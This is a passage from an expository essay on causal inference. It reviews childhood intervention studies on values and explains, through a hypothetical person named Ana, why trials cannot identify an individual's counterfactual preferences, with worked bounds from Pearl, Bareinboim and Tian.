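Preschool seems to have made children more egalitarian, while the parenting program made them more willing to accept inequality for a larger total. In the fourth decision, children divided coins between themselves and another child, and neither program detectably changed how much they kept. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that mentoring may have had a different effect because the children in Germany were older and because a volunteer who gives up an afternoon every week is a conspicuous example of generosity.

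The evidence from Chicago Heights is moderately strong. When the researchers combined the decisions about luck and merit, the effect of preschool was just significant (p = 0.046), and so was the parenting program's effect on the third decision (p = 0.030). But with two programs and four decisions, one or two such results could arise by chance. Joint tests of both programs gave p-values of about 0.10 and 0.08, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

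The researchers also found that preschool's effect came mainly from children without siblings, who perhaps had less practice at settling disputes at home. The parenting program's effect came mainly from children with siblings. These subgroups are even smaller, so the pattern is tentative and needs testing in later studies. The follow-up reached only 35 to 38% of each original group, mostly children enrolled in the local school district at the time. The results therefore rest on the assumption that the programs did not affect which families moved away.

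The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina, which enrolled children from 1972 to 1977, changed much more of a childhood. It offered 57 children from poor families an educational program from the first months of life until they started school. The program ran eight hours a day, five days a week and fifty weeks a year, for a total of about 10,000 hours. A control group of 54 children did not attend, but both groups received nutrition, health care and family support.

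Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, had 78 of the participants play economic games at ages 39 to 45. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $20, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers but seldom reject offers that favor them. The adults from the educational program rejected 43.4% of offers that gave them more than half, compared with 4.5% in the control group (standard errors 8.5 and 2.5 percentage points, p < 0.001).

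That is a very large difference, but it comes from only 25 adults in one group and 15 in the other. Everyone else played a version of the game that rarely included generous offers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such a small sample could produce a false positive, but note that the same adults also reported being less happy with generous offers than with equal ones.

The value that the rejections express is uncertain too. These adults may care so much about equality that they give up money to enforce it. Luo and colleagues also mention small-scale societies in which people refuse generous offers to avoid being in the giver's debt.

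The program may have changed participants' values through its effects on their later lives, since more of them finished high school and they reported closer relationships with their parents. This does not bias the estimate of the average effect, because the lottery set only the early environment and later environments followed in their usual way. But participants may have come to dislike inequality because of their later experiences, rather than because the program taught them to at age four.

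### Civic education and school reforms

Schools can also try to teach values directly. *The Making of Civic Virtues*, by Briole, Gurgand and colleagues, reports a trial of one such program in 217 schools in France, Greece and Spain, with 6,211 students in grades 8 and 9. A lottery selected whole schools, which reduces the risk that students in the program would influence the control group. Teachers in the selected schools had two days of training. Their classes then voted on a project about discrimination, social inclusion or cultural diversity and spent about 20 hours on it. A class might perform a play in a retirement home or collect food for homeless people.

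By the end of the school year, students in the selected schools had 11% more friends who differed from them in gender, social background or geographical origin. They also reported more social engagement, and more of them had joined the March 2019 climate strike. In France, where the researchers could use official records, unexcused absences and exclusions from school fell, and an index of behavior rose by 0.27 standard deviations. All these effects were statistically significant.

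Students may behave better without changing their values. A student may stop skipping class because the project is fun, for example. Students who have just spent months on a project against discrimination may also give the answers they know their teachers want. Briole and colleagues cite an earlier American trial of a civics curriculum in which students learned more about civil liberties but did not change their attitudes. Their own trial measured outcomes only in the year of the program, so it cannot show whether the effects lasted. After the lottery, 20 schools dropped out, 15 of them in Greece. The researchers had randomized within small groups of similar schools, and they excluded every group that lost a school.

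The program had the strongest effects on students who already had good grades, were altruistic and took an interest in politics. In the mentoring trial, by contrast, children gained more if their mothers were less prosocial. So we can't assume that a program always does most for children who start out with the least of a value, or with the most. To predict how Ana would have responded to communal schooling, we would first have to find out which pattern, if either, applies to it.

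Governments sometimes change what schools teach without randomly assigning who is affected. Cappelen and colleagues cite *Curriculum and Ideology*, a 2014 study by Davide Cantoni and others, which found that new curricula in Chinese schools changed people's views on political participation and democracy.

A reform can serve as a natural experiment if it reaches some students but not others who are otherwise comparable, such as those a year ahead. Comparing the two groups then identifies the reform's average effect on the students it reached, provided that both groups' views would have developed in the same way without it. A wave of protests that influenced only the younger students would violate this assumption, as would a second reform in the same year. And if the curriculum teaches students which opinions the government favors, they may report those opinions in surveys without holding them.

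### Adoption

Adoption replaces much more of an upbringing than a mentor or a curriculum does. Birth parents supply the genes and the environment in the womb, and adoptive parents supply the home. If adoptees' values resemble their adoptive parents' values, this suggests that the home matters, while a resemblance to birth parents who did not raise them is more likely to come from genes or the environment in the womb.

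Both inferences assume that agencies did not match children to families on anything related to the values being studied. Suppose religiousness is entirely genetic and an agency places the babies of religious mothers with religious couples. The adoptees will resemble their adoptive parents in religiousness even though the home has no effect on it. Adoptive parents' responses to the child, such as the differences in warmth mentioned earlier, also complicate the comparison.

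Even with perfectly random placement, the comparison would show only how adoptees' values vary on average with their adoptive parents' values. Adoptive homes may also be more alike than homes in general, because agencies screen applicants, so studying them may reveal little about the effects of a very different upbringing.

### From one program to a whole upbringing

*Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials of 29 programs that had measured both children's skills and their outcomes in adulthood. The gains in skills faded considerably within two years of the programs' end. Effects on adult outcomes were small, averaging about 0.04 standard deviations, and larger initial gains were only loosely associated with larger effects in adulthood.

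Those trials concerned skills, and values may not follow the same course. The effect of mentoring on prosociality was only slightly smaller after two years, and the selected children were more honest after four years. But Abeler and colleagues measured honesty only once, so the effect could have been shrinking or growing. The Abecedarian adults first played the ultimatum game in middle age, so there are no earlier results to compare. If an average effect fades to nothing, every child may have returned to his or her earlier values, or lasting gains in some children may have offset lasting losses in others.

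Most of these treatments are also tiny compared with an upbringing. The 92 hours with a mentor are about 2% of a child's waking time in a year, and the mentored children still lived with their own families. Even the children in the Abecedarian program went home every evening. Someone who wonders what she would have valued if raised in another religion or country is asking about a change in nearly everything around her for eighteen years.

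We can't multiply the effect of a small program to get the effect of a large one, because several changes in the same direction might reinforce one another, or children might begin to resist. Among the mentored children, those who met their mentors more often were not significantly more honest. That comparison is hard to interpret, because how often a pair met was not randomly assigned, and a friendly child may have kept a mentor interested for longer.

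The families in these trials were not typical either. Most were poor, and those in the mentoring trial had asked for a mentor. When Kosse and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble the German population in income, education, family structure and mothers' behavior and values, the estimated effect grew slightly. Such weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how eager the children were to have a mentor.

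With a very large trial, researchers could estimate effects for ever narrower subgroups, such as unsociable girls with prosocial mothers. They could assess sociability before the lottery and find such girls in both groups. But they could not do the same for people who, like Ana, would put their careers first after an ordinary schooling, because nobody knows which pupils of the communal schools would have done so.

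## Why can no experiment reveal the values one person would have had?

According to *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), no method of causal inference recovers the outcome that an individual would have had under another treatment. Two very simple models show why no number of good trials can, in general, reveal Ana's unobserved potential preference.

### Two models that no study can tell apart

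Bareinboim and colleagues adapt an example of Pearl's into a pair of models about a treatment and recovery. In a version about schools, we toss a fair coin twice for each child. The first toss, U_1, decides the school, so X := U_1. The second toss, U_2, affects the child's later values in a different way in each model.

In the no-effect model,

Y := U_2.

Half of all children come to put community first, whichever school they attend. In the reversal model,

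Y := X·U_2 + (1 − X)(1 − U_2).

This equals U_2 after communal schooling and 1 − U_2 after ordinary schooling, so every child would hold opposite values after the two kinds of school. The four combinations of tosses are equally common:

| U_1, U_2 | School X | No effect: Y_0 | No effect: Y_1 | No effect: actual Y | Reversal: Y_0 | Reversal: Y_1 | Reversal: actual Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
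| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A survey would find in both models that half the adults from each kind of school hold the value. A trial would also give the same results in both, because half of people would hold the value if everyone had communal schooling, and half would if everyone had ordinary schooling. A researcher who saw these results would probably conclude that schooling makes no difference to values. That is true in one model, but in the other, schooling determines whether each person holds the value.

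Ana had ordinary schooling and does not hold the value. In the no-effect model, her second toss must have been 0, and she would not have held the value after communal schooling either. In the reversal model, her second toss must have been 1, and she would have held it. The probability P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) is therefore 0 in one model and 1 in the other.

The earlier pair of models, which we could not tell apart with a survey, involved confounding because families kept certain children out of communal schools. Assigning schools by lottery would have revealed the difference. Here a coin toss already decides the school, independently of everything else about the child, so there is no confounding. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) likewise separates confounding from the further difficulty of linking what happened to a person with what would have happened to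 the same person.

Knowing that schooling influences values would rule out the no-effect model, but it would not reveal what Ana would have valued. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) considers a researcher who knows the causal graph and the result of every possible experiment on its variables. If the graph has an arrow from schooling to the value, even this researcher cannot identify the share of people who lack the value but would have held it after communal schooling. Dividing that share by the share of people who, like Ana, had ordinary schooling and lack the value gives her individual counterfactual. We can estimate the second share, so if her counterfactual were identifiable, the first share would be too. Her counterfactual is therefore not identifiable.

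Shpitser and Pearl explain that experiments give a separate distribution of values for each possible world, one in which everyone had ordinary schooling and one in which everyone had communal schooling. Ana's question is about how each person's values in one world are paired with their values in the other. We can't find this by multiplying the probabilities from the two distributions, because the same background factors affect both of a person's potential preferences.

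### Three populations behind one trial

In the trial from the first section, 60% of pupils put community first after communal schooling and 40% did after ordinary schooling. The three columns below are cross-world joint distributions that fit these results exactly. Each column gives the share of people with each combination of potential preferences.

| Response type | Nobody turns against the value | Independent potential preferences | As much reversal as possible |
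|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the value either way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Holds it only with communal schooling | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Holds it only without communal schooling | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Holds it neither way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Probability that Ana would have held it | 20/60 = 1/3 | 36/60 = 0.6 | 60/60 = 1 |

Every column matches the trial. The people who hold the value either way and those who hold it only with communal schooling add up to 60%, while those who hold it either way and those who hold it only without communal schooling add up to 40%. The two groups that Ana could belong to make up 60% of the population in every column, but the share of them who would have gained the value ranges from a third to all.

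If communal schooling never turns anyone against putting community first, the probability that Ana would have done so is one third, and the choice of school makes a difference to 20% of people. This is the case in the earlier example where students keep the same room-mate in both histories. If the potential preferences are independent, Ana's actual values give no information about what she would have valued, so her probability is the trial's 60%, and the choice of school makes a difference to 52% of people. Independence would be surprising if lasting traits such as sociability affect values after either kind of schooling. If communal schooling turns as many people as possible against the value, Ana would certainly have put community first, but the choice of school would then make a difference to everyone, which is hard to believe.

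We know only three facts about the four unknown shares, one too few to determine them: they add up to 100%, 60% of people hold the value after communal schooling, and 40% hold it after ordinary schooling. Let q be the share of people who hold the value only without communal schooling. Then 0.4 − q hold it either way, 0.2 + q hold it only with communal schooling, and 0.4 − q hold it neither way. The probability that Ana, who holds the value after communal schooling, would not have held it after ordinary schooling is (0.2 + q)/0.6, and every q from 0 to 0.4 fits the trial.

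### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that examples like these are typical. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem is about when the answers at one level of Pearl's hierarchy determine the answers at a higher level. For a given true structural causal model, the counterfactual level *collapses* to the interventional level if every model that matches the true one on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals. Collapse to the level of association is defined in the same way. If the counterfactual level collapsed for schooling and values, we could run enough trials, build any model that fit them and use it to work out what Ana would have valued.

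The theorem covers models with no causal loops and a finite set of observable variables, each with finitely many possible values. Models that agree on every counterfactual statement count as one, so each group of such models is one point in a space of probabilities. According to the theorem, the points at which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume.

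In the informal version of the theorem, the hierarchy "almost never" collapses. This means that a model drawn at random from this space, using any smooth probability distribution, has zero probability of being one with a collapse. Such models still exist, just as an infinitely thin line across a dartboard exists even though a dart has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

In the school lottery, for example, the shares of the four response types add up to 100%, and the possible combinations of shares form a tetrahedron with a corner for each type. A trial determines all four shares only if everybody or nobody holds the value after one of the two kinds of schooling. Those populations lie along four of the tetrahedron's edges, which make up none of its volume.

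In the first of the proof's two parts, Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every model, another model predicts the same associations but different effects of interventions. One way to build such a model is to let a single hidden background factor determine all the variables, so that they vary together without influencing one another.

The argument for the counterfactual level changes the true model slightly, in a way that no experiment can detect. It takes two settings of the background factors that lead to different outcomes after the same intervention, and swaps these outcomes with a small probability. Suppose the true population is the one in which nobody turns against the value. Take 1% of the population from those who hold the value either way and 1% from those who hold it neither way, and swap only the values they would have after communal schooling. The first group would now lose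 the value in a communal school, and the second would gain it. The trial still gives 60% and 40%, but Ana's probability rises from 20/60 (33%) to 21/60 (35%). Such a swap is possible in nearly any model, because it requires little more than some variation in how people respond.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give an exception in which X is a coin toss and Y := X. In terms of schools, everyone with communal schooling holds the value and nobody with ordinary schooling does. Any model that fits these results must give every person the value that goes with each school, so Ana would certainly have put community first if she had had communal schooling. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that among finite models, any fully deterministic one leads to collapse. In the comparison with nondeterministic models, "deterministic" meant only that nothing was left to chance once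 every background factor was fixed. Here it also means that nothing may vary between people.

Some effects of upbringing are nearly the same for everyone. Nearly every child who grows up in a Hungarian-speaking village learns Hungarian, so we can be confident that Ana would speak it if she had grown up there. We can't be as confident about what she would have valued, because people with very similar upbringings often have different values.

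The example of language also shows that the theorem leaves open how much the rival models disagree. If 99% of pupils held the value after communal schooling, at most 1% of the population could lack it after both kinds of schooling, so Ana's probability would be at least 59/60. The exact probability would still not be identifiable, but the range would be narrow enough for most purposes.

The theorem also doesn't rule out causal inference, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. It compares the true model with every other model that has the same variables, however strange, and an assumption can exclude many of these. Shpitser and Pearl provide a procedure that determines, for any causal graph, which counterfactuals a full set of experiments would identify. Some are identifiable, but Ana's is not.

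Stronger assumptions can settle Ana's case too. If we assume that communal schooling turns nobody against the value, then q = 0 and the answer is one third. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (2026) studies restrictions of this general kind, which exclude some combinations of potential outcomes. But no trial design can guarantee that this assumption holds, because none can prevent a school from turning some children against the value. A trial that gives 60% and 40% can't confirm that q is zero either, since it would give the same results if q were 0.1.

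### Values on a scale

The difficulty remains when a score measures how strongly people hold a value. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) proves this in a short lemma. Among people with the same measured characteristics, two models can have the same distribution of scores after each kind of schooling but differ in the cross-world correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between a person's potential scores under the two kinds of schooling. If schooling is as good as random among these people, the models predict exactly the same data, but they can give different expected scores for the same person under the schooling they did not receive.

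The proof uses normal distributions. Let μ_0 and μ_1 be the average scores after ordinary and communal schooling, and σ_0 and σ_1 the standard deviations. If the two potential preferences are jointly normal, a person who scores y after ordinary schooling has an expected score after communal schooling of

E(Y_1 | Y_0 = y) = μ_1 + ρ(σ_1/σ_0)(y − μ_0).

A trial can estimate every term on the right-hand side of the equation except the correlation, ρ. In the graded version of the trial, the average score is 0 after ordinary schooling and 0.5 after communal schooling, both standard deviations are 1, and Ana scores −1 after ordinary schooling. Her expected score after communal schooling is therefore 0.5 − ρ. This is −0.4 if the correlation is 0.9, which is below the average for ordinary pupils, but 0.5 if the correlation is 0 and 1.4 if it is −0.9.

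If someone's actual score is exactly average, their expected counterfactual score is 0.5 whatever the correlation ρ. But the data do not show how uncertain that prediction is, because the variance of the counterfactual score is 1 − ρ², which could be anything from nearly 0 to 1.

An ordinary-looking equation can include an unstated assumption about ρ. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes an imaginary drug trial in which average health rises from about 7.8 at a dose of 4 to about 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and had a health of 5, which is 2.8 below the average for that dose. A researcher might write health as the average for the dose plus a background factor U. Under this equation, Alice would also have been 2.8 below average at a dose of 6, so her health would have been 6.9.

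De Lara's alternative model reverses the sign of U for doses above 5. Alice's health at a dose of 6 would then have been 12.6, which is 2.8 above average. Because U is equally likely to be positive or negative, reversing its sign leaves the distribution of health at every dose unchanged, so no trial could detect it. Researchers usually add U to the average without reversing its sign, and so assume one of the possible answers for Alice. De Lara argues that such choices are unfalsifiable and that researchers should make them openly.

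### Larger samples and more trials

A larger trial would not answer Ana's question, even if it included every child in the world. Increasing each group from 100 pupils to 10,000 would reduce the standard error of the 60% figure from about 5 percentage points to about half a point. But all three populations in the table would produce exactly 60% and 40%, so a more precise estimate could not distinguish between them.

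We could learn how values are distributed after other upbringings by testing schools that are half communal or by starting communal schooling at different ages. But each child would still have only one upbringing, so we could not observe the values that child would have had after a different one.

### Knowing more about Ana

Detailed information about Ana is more promising. Suppose researchers measured sociability before the lottery in the imaginary population of sociable and contrary children. Among the unsociable children, they would find that 0% held the value after ordinary schooling and 50% after communal schooling. Only one joint distribution fits these figures, so Ana's probability would be exactly 50%. This is the theorem's exceptional case again, but within a subgroup. If the researchers also measured contrariness, they could say for certain what Ana would have valued.

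That works because the two traits determine everything in the example. Real measurements leave some differences between people unexplained, so several joint distributions fit the data in every subgroup. More measurements can still narrow the possibilities. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) uses background characteristics to tighten the bounds on the joint distribution, but these bounds do not identify it.

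Even if we knew everything about Ana's genes and family, we probably couldn't determine exactly what she would have valued if raised differently, because some differences in people's attitudes come from influences that family members do not share, as the German twin study found.

Some of the relevant background factors may also have left no trace in Ana's life. Suppose her reaction to communal schooling would have depended on how well she coped with sharing a kitchen with thirty other children. If nothing at her ordinary school tested this, no record of her childhood will show it. A personality test today might, but her schooling may have affected the result, so it might not describe the child who would have entered the communal school.

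### Changing her environment later

Ana could move into a communal household at 35, and we could see whether her values change. Doctors sometimes compare drugs for chronic conditions such as migraine in a similar way, giving a patient one drug for a month and another the next. The comparison is informative if the first drug has worn off and the illness has not changed.

This method is poorly suited to studying upbringing. There is little reason to ask what Ana would have valued after a different upbringing unless some of the effects of an upbringing last, and if they do, she brings them with her to the communal household. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) makes the general point that we cannot re-run an experiment on people who have already had a treatment to see how they would have behaved without it.

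In the earlier example based on Petit's model, a communal period followed by an ordinary one led to a value of ¼, and the opposite order led to ½. If the two periods are childhood and adulthood, Ana would have ended up at ¼ after a communal upbringing and an ordinary adult life, but moving into the communal household as an adult takes her to ½. The move shows how someone with Ana's history responds to communal life as an adult. To infer her other potential preference from that response, we would need to know how values develop from one period to the next.

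### Raising a sibling differently

Suppose Ana has an identical twin, Eva, who has the same genes and parents but went to a communal school. We can observe Eva's values after that schooling. Researchers sometimes treat twins as each other's counterfactuals. Bodik studies whether babies survive their first year using American birth records of same-sex twins who both weighed less than 2 kilograms, and treats the heavier and lighter twin in each pair this way.

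But Eva's value is her own Y_1, which may differ from Ana's even if the sisters were identical when they started school. In the earlier example of room-mates assigned by lot, the probability that Ana would have put community first after communal schooling was 33% if she kept the same room-mate. Eva gets her own room-mate, so her probability of putting community first is 60%. A study of thousands of such twins would confirm the 60% but would not reveal the 33%.

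Researchers could check how good a substitute a twin is by sending some pairs to the same school. If the twins in each pair always ended up with the same values, whether their school was ordinary or communal, Eva would show us what Ana would have valued. This assumes that one twin's schooling doesn't affect the other's values, which is doubtful for sisters who talk every evening. In practice, twins who share a home and a school often disagree, so the check would fail.

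If Ana has no twin, researchers can match her with an unrelated communal pupil of the same age, background and temperament. Bodik points out that this assumes a cross-world correlation of zero. The researchers match only on characteristics they have measured, so they would choose the same person for Ana whether she put her career or her community first.

### Asking her

Ana knows more about herself than any researcher does, so we might ask her what she would have valued. Researchers have asked similar questions about changes much smaller than a different upbringing. Graham and Coppock (2021) gave people a piece of information, asked for their opinion, and then asked them to imagine how they would have answered without that information. The difference between the two answers measures the effect a respondent believes the information had. Graham and Coppock checked the accuracy of these beliefs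 by comparing them with the average effect in a randomized experiment.

Evidence from economics is mixed on whether people can accurately estimate their own counterfactual outcomes. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) surveyed entrants in a business plan competition that gave winners about $50,000 each. Winners and losers estimated how their businesses would be doing if they had had the opposite result. The losers' expectations were reasonably accurate in some respects, but McKenzie concluded in a World Bank blog post that such expectations are no substitute for an impact evaluation. By contrast, in a trial of training and cash grants in Africa, Jakiela and co-authors found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programs affected their choice of occupation.

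Businesses and jobs are easier to imagine than different values. When Ana imagines life after a communal school, she uses the values she has now. She may picture herself bored by the cooking rota and longing to get back to her own work, although a girl who had grown up with the rota might have enjoyed it.

Even if people's answers were perfectly accurate on average, that would not show that individual answers are right. Suppose researchers ask everyone from the ordinary schools in our trial, and 60% reply that they would have put community first after communal schooling, which matches the trial exactly. The 60% might be everyone who holds the value now plus a third of the rest. Those answers describe the population in which communal schooling turns nobody against the value. But the 60% could also be exactly those who do not hold the value now, and those answers describe the population in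 which it turns as many people as possible against the value. We cannot use the trial to decide which set of answers to believe.

Ana's memories are still useful evidence about her temperament as a child, as an old school report would be. But they are memories of the childhood she had, so we need a model to infer from them the values she would have formed in the other one.

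## How close can data come to an answer?

There is an exact answer to how many people whose families chose an ordinary school would have put community first if they had gone to a communal one, although it describes the group and not Ana alone.

Suppose Ana's parents chose her school themselves. In her country, half of all families choose a communal school and half choose an ordinary one. A survey finds that 80% of adults from communal schools put community first, compared with 20% from ordinary schools. The trial from the earlier sections took place in the same country and, as before, found that 60% put community first after communal schooling and 40% did after ordinary schooling.

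### Combining a survey with a trial

The trial's 60% describes what would happen if every child went to a communal school. We can split it according to what the family would have chosen:

P(Y_1 = 1) = P(Y_1 = 1, X = 1) + P(Y_1 = 1, X = 0)

If a family chose a communal school, the child's value after communal schooling is simply the value he or she now holds. The survey therefore gives us the first term on the right, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. That leaves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the second term. Since half of all families chose ordinary schools, the share we want is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. For any two upbringings x and x′, the formula is

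P(Y_x | x′) = [P(Y_x) − P(Y, x)] / P(x′).

The same subtraction gives the figure for children whose families chose communal schools, had they gone to ordinary schools instead: (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 60%.

| Family's choice | Hold the value after ordinary schooling | Hold the value after communal schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary school | 20% | 40% |
| Communal school | 60% | 80% |
| All families | 40% | 60% |

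The survey shows only the 20% and the 80%. The school accounts for 20 of the 60 points between them, and a difference between the two kinds of family accounts for the other 40.

The calculation assumes that the survey and the trial cover the same population, and that a child whose family chose a communal school would have held the same value if a lottery had sent the child there. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) derives inequalities that can expose a failure of these assumptions. In this example, the survey found that 40% of the population had communal schooling and hold the value, while 10% had it and do not, so the trial's figure for communal schooling has to lie between 40% and 90%. If the trial had found 30%, the formula would give an impossible −20%. That could mean that the trial recruited unusual families, or that parents who lose a lottery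 make fun of the school. A figure within the limits doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

Subtraction also fails to give a single answer if there are more than two kinds of school. Suppose 40% of families choose communal schools, 40% choose ordinary ones and 20% choose religious ones, while the trial's figure for communal schooling is still 60%. If 80% of the communal group hold the value, they contribute 32 of those 60 points, and the other two groups contribute the remaining 28. If everyone in the religious group would have held the value after communal schooling, that group accounts for 20 of the 28 points. The other 8 come from the ordinary group, which means 20% of that group would have held it. If nobody in the religious group would have held it, all 28 points come from the ordinary group, and its figure is 70%.

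### Recording a choice before overriding it

A different kind of trial removes this uncertainty. In an ordinary trial, a lottery replaces the family's decision, so nobody learns what the family would have chosen. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a procedure called counterfactual randomization, in which researchers record what a person would naturally have received and then assign something at random. A school lottery would do this if every family named its first choice on a form and then received a random school regardless of that choice. Researchers could group the families by first choice, follow up each group separately, and fill in the whole table by observation, however many kinds of school there were.

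Real school lotteries usually distribute places only among children whose parents applied for them, so a family that wants an ordinary school never enters the draw for a communal one. The application form also has to show what parents would really have done, but parents who expect a popular school to be full may name a safer choice first.

Knowing people's natural choices can change the conclusion of a trial. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a made-up example in which an officer in a drug program decides who gets intensive counseling. When a trial assigns counseling at random, 22.5% of participants overcome their addiction with it and 60.5% do so without it. Based on these rates alone, it seems best to stop the counseling. If the officer first records whom he would have sent, the results can be separated by his choice. Counseling raises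 the success rate from 35% to 65% among the 15% he would not have sent and lowers it from 65% to 15% among everyone else, so he has been sending the wrong people.

For schooling, such a trial would show whether communal schools mostly influence children whose parents already wanted one, but its results would still describe groups. Among children whose families chose an ordinary school, as Ana's did, 40% would have held the value after communal schooling. We also know that Ana does not hold it now. Her own chance of holding it after communal schooling could therefore be lower or higher than 40%, depending on how children's values after one kind of schooling relate to the values the same children would have had after the other.

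### Where experiments stop

Some experiments can show outcomes for the same person under two different conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2025 paper describes a college that uses one computer model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. Researchers can send the same application to both models under names that suggest different races. They then observe the applicant's admission decision under one perceived race and scholarship decision under another.

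This works because the two decisions come from separate processes. But Ana's two potential preferences come from the same process, in which a child who attends a given school becomes an adult with certain values. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a person can go through any given process only once.

They use this assumption to derive a test for whether an experiment could, in principle, sample a given combination of variables. We list the variables in the question and everything that influences them, and check whether any variable appears under two conflicting conditions. To learn how children from ordinary-school families would turn out after communal schooling, we need to observe X and Y_1 together. Each appears only once, so an experiment can observe both. Ana's question adds her actual value Y, which is Y_0 because she had ordinary schooling. The same variable now appears under both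 kinds of schooling, and no experiment can record Y_0 and Y_1 together.

We calculated the 40% by subtraction, without sampling it directly. The 2026 paper proves that no such calculation can answer questions like Ana's. Its theorem applies when researchers know the causal graph, the graph has no loops, each variable has finitely many values, and every combination of values has a probability above zero. The equations can take any form that fits the graph. Under these conditions, a quantity that no counterfactual randomization could sample even in principle is not identifiable from the full set of quantities that such experiments can sample.

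The proof relies on an algorithm that breaks a question into factors and looks for each one in the data. Raghavan and Bareinboim show that the algorithm finds an answer whenever one exists. Ana's question requires a factor that contains both Y_0 and Y_1. Each person in the data contributes only one of these, and adding, multiplying or dividing the available probabilities cannot produce a factor that contains both.

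The Causal Hierarchy Theorem already showed that in nearly all models, ordinary trials cannot provide an answer. The new theorem extends this limit to trials that record natural choices. It requires every outcome to have some probability, so exceptions like the school that instills a value in every pupil do not arise. It does not apply when researchers restrict the equations, for example by assuming that communal schooling turns nobody against the value. Yang and Bareinboim point out in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that models with stronger assumptions let researchers answer more questions but are harder to refute by experiment.

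### The range that remains for Ana

Data can still exclude many answers. Take 100 people whose families, like Ana's, chose an ordinary school. Twenty of them hold the value and 80, including Ana, do not. We also know that 40 of the 100 would have held it after communal schooling, though not which 40.

At most 20 of those 40 can be people who already hold the value, so at least 20 are among the 80 who do not. At the other extreme, all 40 are among the 80. Ana's probability therefore lies between 20/80 and 40/80, or between 25% and 50%. Two populations produce these extremes:

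| Response type, among people whose families chose ordinary schools | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the value either way | 20% | 0% |
| Holds it only with communal schooling | 20% | 40% |
| Holds it only without communal schooling | 0% | 20% |
| Holds it neither way | 60% | 40% |
| Probability that Ana would have held it | 25% | 50% |

In symbols, the bounds in the 2026 paper are

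lower: max{0, [P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / P(Y = 0 | X = 0)}

upper: min{1, P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0) / P(Y = 0 | X = 0)}

With our numbers, these are (0.4 − 0.2)/0.8 and 0.4/0.8. Tian and Pearl express their bounds through the survey and the trial:

lower: max{0, [P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)}

upper: min{1, [P(Y_1 = 1) − P(X = 1, Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)}

These give (0.6 − 0.5)/0.4 and (0.6 − 0.4)/0.4, again 25% and 50%. The two versions agree whenever there are only two upbringings, because subtraction then gives the same information as recording families' choices. With three or more upbringings, recording the choices can narrow the range.

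Tian and Pearl found their bounds by treating the problem as an optimization. There are four response types and two choices of school, so every person belongs to one of eight groups. The survey and the trial fix certain sums of the groups' sizes, and a computer program finds the lowest and highest answers consistent with those sums. Since the search covers every possible population, nobody can narrow these bounds without more data or assumptions.

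The survey alone would leave Ana's probability anywhere from 0 to 100%, and adding the trial narrows it to between 25% and 50%. Unlike a margin of error, this range does not shrink as the sample grows, and 37%, near the middle, is no better supported than 25%. Still, the range is enough to show that Ana was not more likely than not to put community first after communal schooling, which is often the question people care about.

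If Ana had taken part in the trial instead, her range would have been the much wider one from the previous section, from one third to 100%. A lottery would have chosen her school, so we could not have inferred anything about her family from it and would have had to compare her with everyone. Because her parents chose the school, we can compare her with a narrower group, people who less often come to hold the value whichever school they attend.

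If the trial recorded first choices, it could narrow the range even for a participant whose own form went missing. In every 100 children, 60 lack the value after ordinary schooling. Of these 60, 40 come from families that wanted an ordinary school, and between 10 and 20 of those 40 would have gained the value from communal schooling. The other 20 come from families that wanted a communal school, and by the same reasoning between 10 and 20 of them would have gained it. In total, between 20 and 40 of the 60 would have gained the value, so the upper bound falls from 100% to two thirds.

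Courts have faced a similar problem when deciding whether an exposure caused a person's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required the illness to be more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. If there is no confounding, that guarantees a probability above 50% that the person would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The case of someone who went to a communal school in the trial and puts community first would not meet this standard, because the value is only one and a half times as common after communal schooling. The probability that this person would not have put community first without that schooling is at least one third.

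### Knowing more about the person

Information from before a child's schooling, such as families' choices, can narrow the range. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) explains the general method, which is to calculate the bounds separately for people who share some earlier characteristic. Suppose a test at age five classifies children as cooperative or independent, and both the survey and the trial recorded the results. Of our 100 people from ordinary-school families, 50 were in each category.

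| Test at age five | Hold the value after ordinary schooling | Would hold it after communal schooling | Range for someone who does not hold it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 18 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 53% to 100% |
| Independent | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 6% to 10% |

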